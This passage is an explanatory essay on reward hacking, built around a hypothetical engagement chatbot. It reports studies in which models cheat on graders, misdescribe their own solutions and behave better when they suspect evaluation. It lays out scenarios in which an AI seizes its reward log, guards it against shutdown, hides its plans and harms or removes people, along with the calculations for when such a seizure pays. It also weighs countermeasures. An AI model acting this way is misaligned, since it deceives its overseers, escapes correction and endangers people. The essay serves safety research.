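That result is hard to explain by reward-seeking alone. The model earned similar rewards for similar cheating in both cases, but what it learned depended on whether cheating broke a rule. Training seems to have taught the model whose cheating broke the rules that it was the kind of system that does forbidden things, and the other that this was an unusual task with unusual rules. This looks more like goal misgeneralisation than a desire for the reward signal. A model that wanted reward would also have no obvious reason to sabotage safety research, unless it expected the research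 to restrict its access to reward.

Højmark and colleagues note that the remedy only partly solves the problem and can still lead to undesirable behaviour in other situations. It would also be an odd fit for an engagement chatbot. The company could tell the chatbot that keeping people talking is only a game for the purposes of training, but it would presumably want the released product to keep people talking too.

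### When models do not learn to cheat

Other experiments are more reassuring. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, found that models learned slowly, if at all, to hack their rewards. This fits the point that training can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally. MacDiarmid's team had told their model about possible cheats, and Denison's had given theirs a series of tasks that led from one kind of cheating to the next. A model without that help may finish training before it finds a cheat that earns reward.

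Such results are evidence against the idea that any system trained by reward will soon discover how to exploit that reward, but they can't guarantee that larger models won't. A very capable model may have learned from its training data how tests fail, and it can plan a cheat it has never tried. The difference between EleutherAI's results and METR's could come from the models, the tasks or the amount of training.

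In June 2026, OpenAI researchers reported that good behaviour, like bad, can spread: training a model on beneficial traits also improved its behaviour in situations they had not trained it on. Together with the Anthropic study, this suggests that models generalise from the kind of behaviour that training rewards, as well as from the fact that it earns reward. If so, it would matter whether a company rewarded a chatbot only for minutes of conversation or also for letting a tired user go to bed. Rewarding both might teach the chatbot something about how to treat people, although it would reduce engagement somewhat.

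### Whether lower rates mean better goals

The newest models cheat less in several tests. The security company Gray Swan, which tracks cheating by AI models, found less of it in the latest ones towards the end of 2026. *A Science of Scheming*, a page where Apollo Research collects its findings on new models, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did so in 0.17%.

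A fall that large could mean that Astra has better goals, or only that it is better at telling when someone is grading it. In 41–51% of samples, Astra remarked that it might be in an evaluation. If these figures apply to the label test, and all the falsification took place in the samples without such a remark, the rate in those samples would still be only about 0.35%. The suspicions Astra stated therefore can't explain the whole improvement, though unstated ones might. Apollo Research had only three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

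Google's Gemini 4 Argon raised the same difficulty in October. It misbehaved much less often than earlier models but mentioned being tested much more often. When the testers asked whether it was in an evaluation, it greeted the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". If a model writes its reasoning for an audience, that reasoning is poor evidence of why it behaves well.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to separate the two explanations by changing a single line. The test was a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. In one version, the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Here is how often two of Anthropic's models cheated:

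| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Being told about the test changed the newer model's behaviour a lot but hardly affected the older one. Knowledge of the grader therefore seems to explain part of Fable 5.2's good behaviour. It does not obviously explain the drop from 57% to 34% when neither model had been told anything. That drop could come from better goals or from suspicions the newer model formed on its own.

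Even the fall to 7% could have a more benign explanation. A model that reads a sentence about measuring behaviour can also infer that somebody cares how it does the work, and it might become more careful because it wants to please its developers. Højmark and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when they taught models about only one party's preference. A stronger test would need a benchmark that rewarded cheating while the developers clearly opposed it.

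peralice calls the work tentative, since it took only a couple of days. On a wider set of temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But some of the cases that at first looked like grading errors turned out to be ones in which Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its own solution. On an ordinary programming task with an accidental flaw, it exploited the flaw. peralice's impression is that it lies, overclaims and takes advantage of weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5, and that the large improvement is confined to tests a model can recognise as traps.

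Researchers can also approach the question through experiments on a model's internal activity, which do not depend on what the model has been told. Højmark and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5's internal representations differ between tasks that are easy to exploit and tasks that are not, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, its reward in training fell, so the representation had been contributing to that reward. But the system card reports that the changes in behaviour were mainly superficial, such as fewer of the stylistic and presentational habits that graders encourage. The researchers saw no serious rise in misconduct.

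Suppressing Fable 5's awareness of a grader did not reveal worse behaviour, which is modest evidence that more than fear of the grader kept it honest. The evidence is modest because the suppression may have been incomplete and because people were still checking the tested model's work. An engagement chatbot that had become superintelligent would not need this suppression, because it could find out for itself whether anyone was still able to grade it.

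## What a system would do after taking control of its reward

Suppose the engagement chatbot has broken into the company's log and can write any number there. One forecast is that it then does nothing else, like an addict with an unlimited supply, and harms no one. Another is that it keeps thinking clearly and uses all its abilities to prevent anyone from ever cutting off its access to the log.

### The inert addict

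A participant in *AGI and Wireheading*, an online discussion, predicts that an AI able to modify its own brain would give itself an easier reward and remove its pains, and would then be "no more dangerous than an out-of-control drug addict". Yampolskiy reports a commercial version of this view, that nobody has a reason to fund such machines because they would have no interest in following orders.

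Lenat's Eurisko set some precedent for this when it spent nights doing nothing. Tomasik expects simple learners like his light-seeking robot to get stuck and achieve little. He thinks animals need boredom and diminishing returns to avoid getting stuck too, since a learner without them may keep using one source of reward until it dies of exhaustion.

But a superintelligent chatbot would know that people might interrupt it, which these simple systems do not. Another participant in the discussion suggests that human addicts are harmless partly because a flood of dopamine impairs their thinking. If reward affected an AI in the same way, anyone could switch it off. But a large number in a log would not impair the chatbot's reasoning. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, an account of the paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, compares their agent to a heroin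 addict but finds no reason why its thinking would be impaired.

### The guarded signal

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that an AI in control of its reward could still use more resources, either to store a larger reward number or to protect its supply of reward. As an extreme case, Yampolskiy describes a machine that turns the matter of the universe into memory to store an ever larger number. Each extra bit of memory doubles the largest whole number a computer can store, so a chatbot that valued the number in proportion to its size would have a strong incentive to acquire more memory.

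Cohen, Hutter and Osborne concentrate on how an agent would guard its supply of reward, which matters even if the reward can't go any higher. In Oxford's example, an agent rewarded when its camera detects a smile glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens. It might then eliminate any real person who could remove the photograph. After that, it would spend energy on an "ever-more-secure fortress" for its sensors, including protection from comets, until people had no energy left to grow food.

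Cohen said on the Hear This Idea podcast that such an agent would act to cut the risk of losing its maximal reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million. If the agent stood to lose all million years of reward, this would add about eleven months of expected reward. That is a tiny fraction of the total, but the agent has no better use for the energy.

*AGI and Wireheading* considers the objection that killing everyone takes far more effort than is needed to protect a switch. Addicts usually hide their habit rather than murder their families. An AI could kill the first person who approached the switch and threaten the rest, and after perhaps hundreds of deaths people would leave it alone. In reply, the paper compares the AI to a chess player with a won game, who still takes a pawn if this raises the chance of winning from 99.999% to 99.9991%, because the player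 has to make some move and that one is the best available.

The reply is convincing for a system whose only goal is its reward signal, because such a system has no reason to save energy unless using it lowers the reward. The objection is stronger before the system is secure, when attacking people might be the quickest way to get switched off. The chatbot would then do better to continue ordinary conversations and keep the numbers in the log believable.

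Cohen doubts that other AIs would work as guards if they also want reward. A more advanced agent could offer to secure maximal reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. He expects even two equally powerful agents to cooperate, since one defence against comets would protect both. The argument assumes that the guards, like the agent, care about their own reward over a long period.

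### How far ahead the system cares

Suppose the chatbot receives a reward of 1 at each step for as long as it controls its signal. It counts each reward g times as much as the one before, and has a chance h of losing the signal for good after each step. The expected value of its position is

1 + g(1 − h) + g²(1 − h)² + … = 1/(1 − g(1 − h))

Here is what it gains by making the signal safer:

| Discount g | Value if h is 1% | Value if h is 0.1% | Value if h is zero |
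|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.999999 | 100 | 999 | 1,000,000 |

With g at 0.9, cutting the risk to a tenth raises the value by 8%, while with g at 0.999 the same cut multiplies it by more than five. The most far-sighted chatbot in the table would gain about 999,000 in value by removing the last 0.1% of risk, so it would still have a strong reason to reduce a risk that small.

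A small gain can still justify a large project if the chatbot gives up nothing to carry it out. Once the chatbot controls the log, it may be able to collect full reward while it builds defences. The delay is the main restraint on a short-sighted chatbot. If the defences take 100 steps to build, the expected gain falls to less than a hundred-thousandth of one step's reward when g is 0.9, but is still about 136 steps' reward when g is 0.999. When g is 0.9, even a slight risk that building the defences would alarm the operators could outweigh the gain.

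The forecast that the system becomes inert is therefore most plausible for a system that cares only about the near future or can't foresee an interruption. A far-sighted planner would behave as the second forecast says if it had the power. Several proposals for making a reward-seeking AI safer try to keep it in the first group or make seizing its reward less attractive.

### Leaving the reward easy to hack

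The AI researcher Joscha Bach has proposed that a superintelligent AI will not bother with any task harder than hacking its own reward function. He calls this the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of *The Big Lebowski*. If this is right, an easily hacked reward is a kind of safeguard, because an AI that discovers the hack early has no need to become more intelligent. Safety research that blocks the easy hacks may unintentionally push the AI towards more dangerous ones.

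Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, objected that an AI which had hacked its reward would try to protect both itself and the hacked signal. The valve might work if the AI hacked its reward while it was still too weak to defend it. But a company would switch off a chatbot that only wrote numbers in a log, block that route and try again. Companies want AIs that do useful work, so they will keep fixing the easy hacks whatever safety researchers decide.

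One reply to Wei Dai was that the AI could more easily edit its own expectations so that it predicted a 100% chance of survival. But an AI that judged the edit by its present expectations would see no benefit in it. An AI that didn't understand its own workings might still make the edit by accident, or damage its hardware beyond repair. That would be lucky for people, but the next AI might not make the same mistake.

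### Capping the reward

Designers could also make a system that counts a reward of 1 as 1 and every other number as 0. This limit has to be part of how the system makes decisions, because the system could rewrite a limit in the reward code. A chatbot built this way would gain nothing from extra memory to store a bigger number, and seizing the log could not get it a higher reward than honest work might.

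The chatbot would still prefer a more certain reward of 1. Suppose honest service has a 95% chance of earning the 1, because the operators occasionally penalise the chatbot by mistake. The chatbot would keep serving people if an attempt to seize the log had a 90% chance of success, but would make the attempt if the chance were 97%. The operators could reduce mistaken penalties by acting on only one alarm in six, but this would also make a real seizure less risky. A superintelligence might complete the seizure in a few milliseconds, before anyone could respond to an alarm.

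A cap on reward also doesn't stop the system from guarding its signal. Every reward in the discounting example was already capped at 1, so the rise from 91 to 500 came entirely from keeping the signal longer. Bostrom found the same difficulty with goals that sound modest. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of one of his chapters, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make only ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can always do more to make sure there are ten.

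### Shortening the horizon

A shorter horizon addresses this more directly. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world if it cares only about reward in the next hour. Such an agent could still learn from every earlier hour.

However, the agent must not be able to extend the hour. If a clock ends the period, an agent that can stop the clock can make the period last indefinitely. The safe length then depends on how long the agent would need to stop the clock, which may be much less time than it would need to conquer the world.

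Cohen therefore suggests sealing the agent in an enclosure with a human operator, who asks questions and gives rewards. The agent maximizes only the reward it gets before the operator leaves, and any sign of a leak ends the session early. It might still manipulate the operator into rewarding falsehoods, but it would have no reason to get the operator to carry out plans after leaving. This limits the agent's usefulness to what the operator can understand. But Cohen prefers systems that simply imitate people.

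A public chatbot could hardly work in a sealed room. Its company would also have a commercial reason to lengthen the horizon, because a user who returns every day for a year is worth more than one who talks ten minutes longer tonight. Training with a short horizon also does not guarantee that the network will have one, since a system that learned to seek more conversation might also act now to secure conversations next year.

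### Giving the system what it wants

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) points out that some unwanted motives are easy to satisfy. It compares them to hunger, which is not a moral motive but is compatible with being a good person. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat. If an AI wants a high score from a grader, the developers could give it one, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. To keep the score from affecting the model that people use, they can calculate a training update from it and then leave that update out.

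Developers would find the right payment by offering the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and a 99% chance of whatever it wants most that is cheap to provide, and adjusting the payment until the AI had no clear preference. If all its unwanted motives are cheap to satisfy, it should then attempt a takeover only if it thinks its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times the probability that the developers will keep their promise. That threshold is about 89% for an AI that puts the probability at 90%, but only about 50% for one that puts it at 50%, so the arrangement depends heavily on the AI's trust in the developers.

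Trust may be hard to establish because developers have so much control over what an AI believes. An AI may also hide its motives if it expects disapproval. When Redwood tried the method on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own, though in one of two conversations it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity.

A satisfied AI might also become lazy. If the desire for reward kept it working after its code had failed ten tests, a guaranteed reward could make it give up sooner. Redwood thinks a little extra training might fix this, but the training could also make the AI dissatisfied with its guaranteed reward again. A more worrying case is an AI that also has ambitious goals. If 90% of its motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is a desire for power, satisfying the 90% would leave the desire for power to drive its behavior, although the AI would still risk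 losing its reward if someone caught it seeking power.

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests preparing for this during training. If flawed rewards will teach an AI to cheat, developers could try to make the resulting motive a harmless kind of reward-seeking that they could later satisfy.

Redwood's proposal to satisfy an AI's easily satisfied motives would suit an engagement chatbot that wanted a high number in its log, since the company could just type one in. But this would reward the chatbot whether or not anyone talked to it, removing the incentive the company had built the system around. A chatbot that wanted millions of living people in constant conversation would be much too expensive to satisfy. Redwood mainly hopes the proposal will work for AIs that mostly want to help and can't yet overpower their developers.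 It accepts that the proposal would not keep a vastly more powerful AI under control, because such an AI could be nearly certain of overpowering them.

### What happens to people

For an engagement chatbot with enough power to act on its goal, the likely results are roughly these:

| What the chatbot wants | It cares about the next few minutes | It cares about the distant future |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with living people | It keeps them, and flatters them | It keeps them, and may confine or alter them |
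| Signs of engagement from any partner | It keeps them until it has substitutes ready | It replaces them, and removes them if they are in the way |
| A high number in the log | It ignores them | It removes them as a threat or for their resources |

A system that wants living people has a reason to keep them alive, but no reason to leave them unchanged. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book, Bostrom writes that an AI that planned to make people happy with brain electrodes might first please them in ordinary ways and hide its plan until nobody could stop it. A far-sighted chatbot might similarly hide a plan to alter its users so that they no longer logged off to sleep.

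Artificial conversation partners take time to build, so a chatbot that planned only a few minutes ahead might keep talking to people because they were already there. If it planned further ahead, it would build the artificial partners. The people it no longer needed would then be safe only if its demand for partners had some limit.

The short-sighted chatbot whose only goal is the number is probably the least dangerous of the six. Its replies would stop or become careless, users would complain, and the company could restore the log from a backup. A far-sighted chatbot with the same goal would predict this, so it would have strong reason to keep its replies excellent until nobody could change the log.
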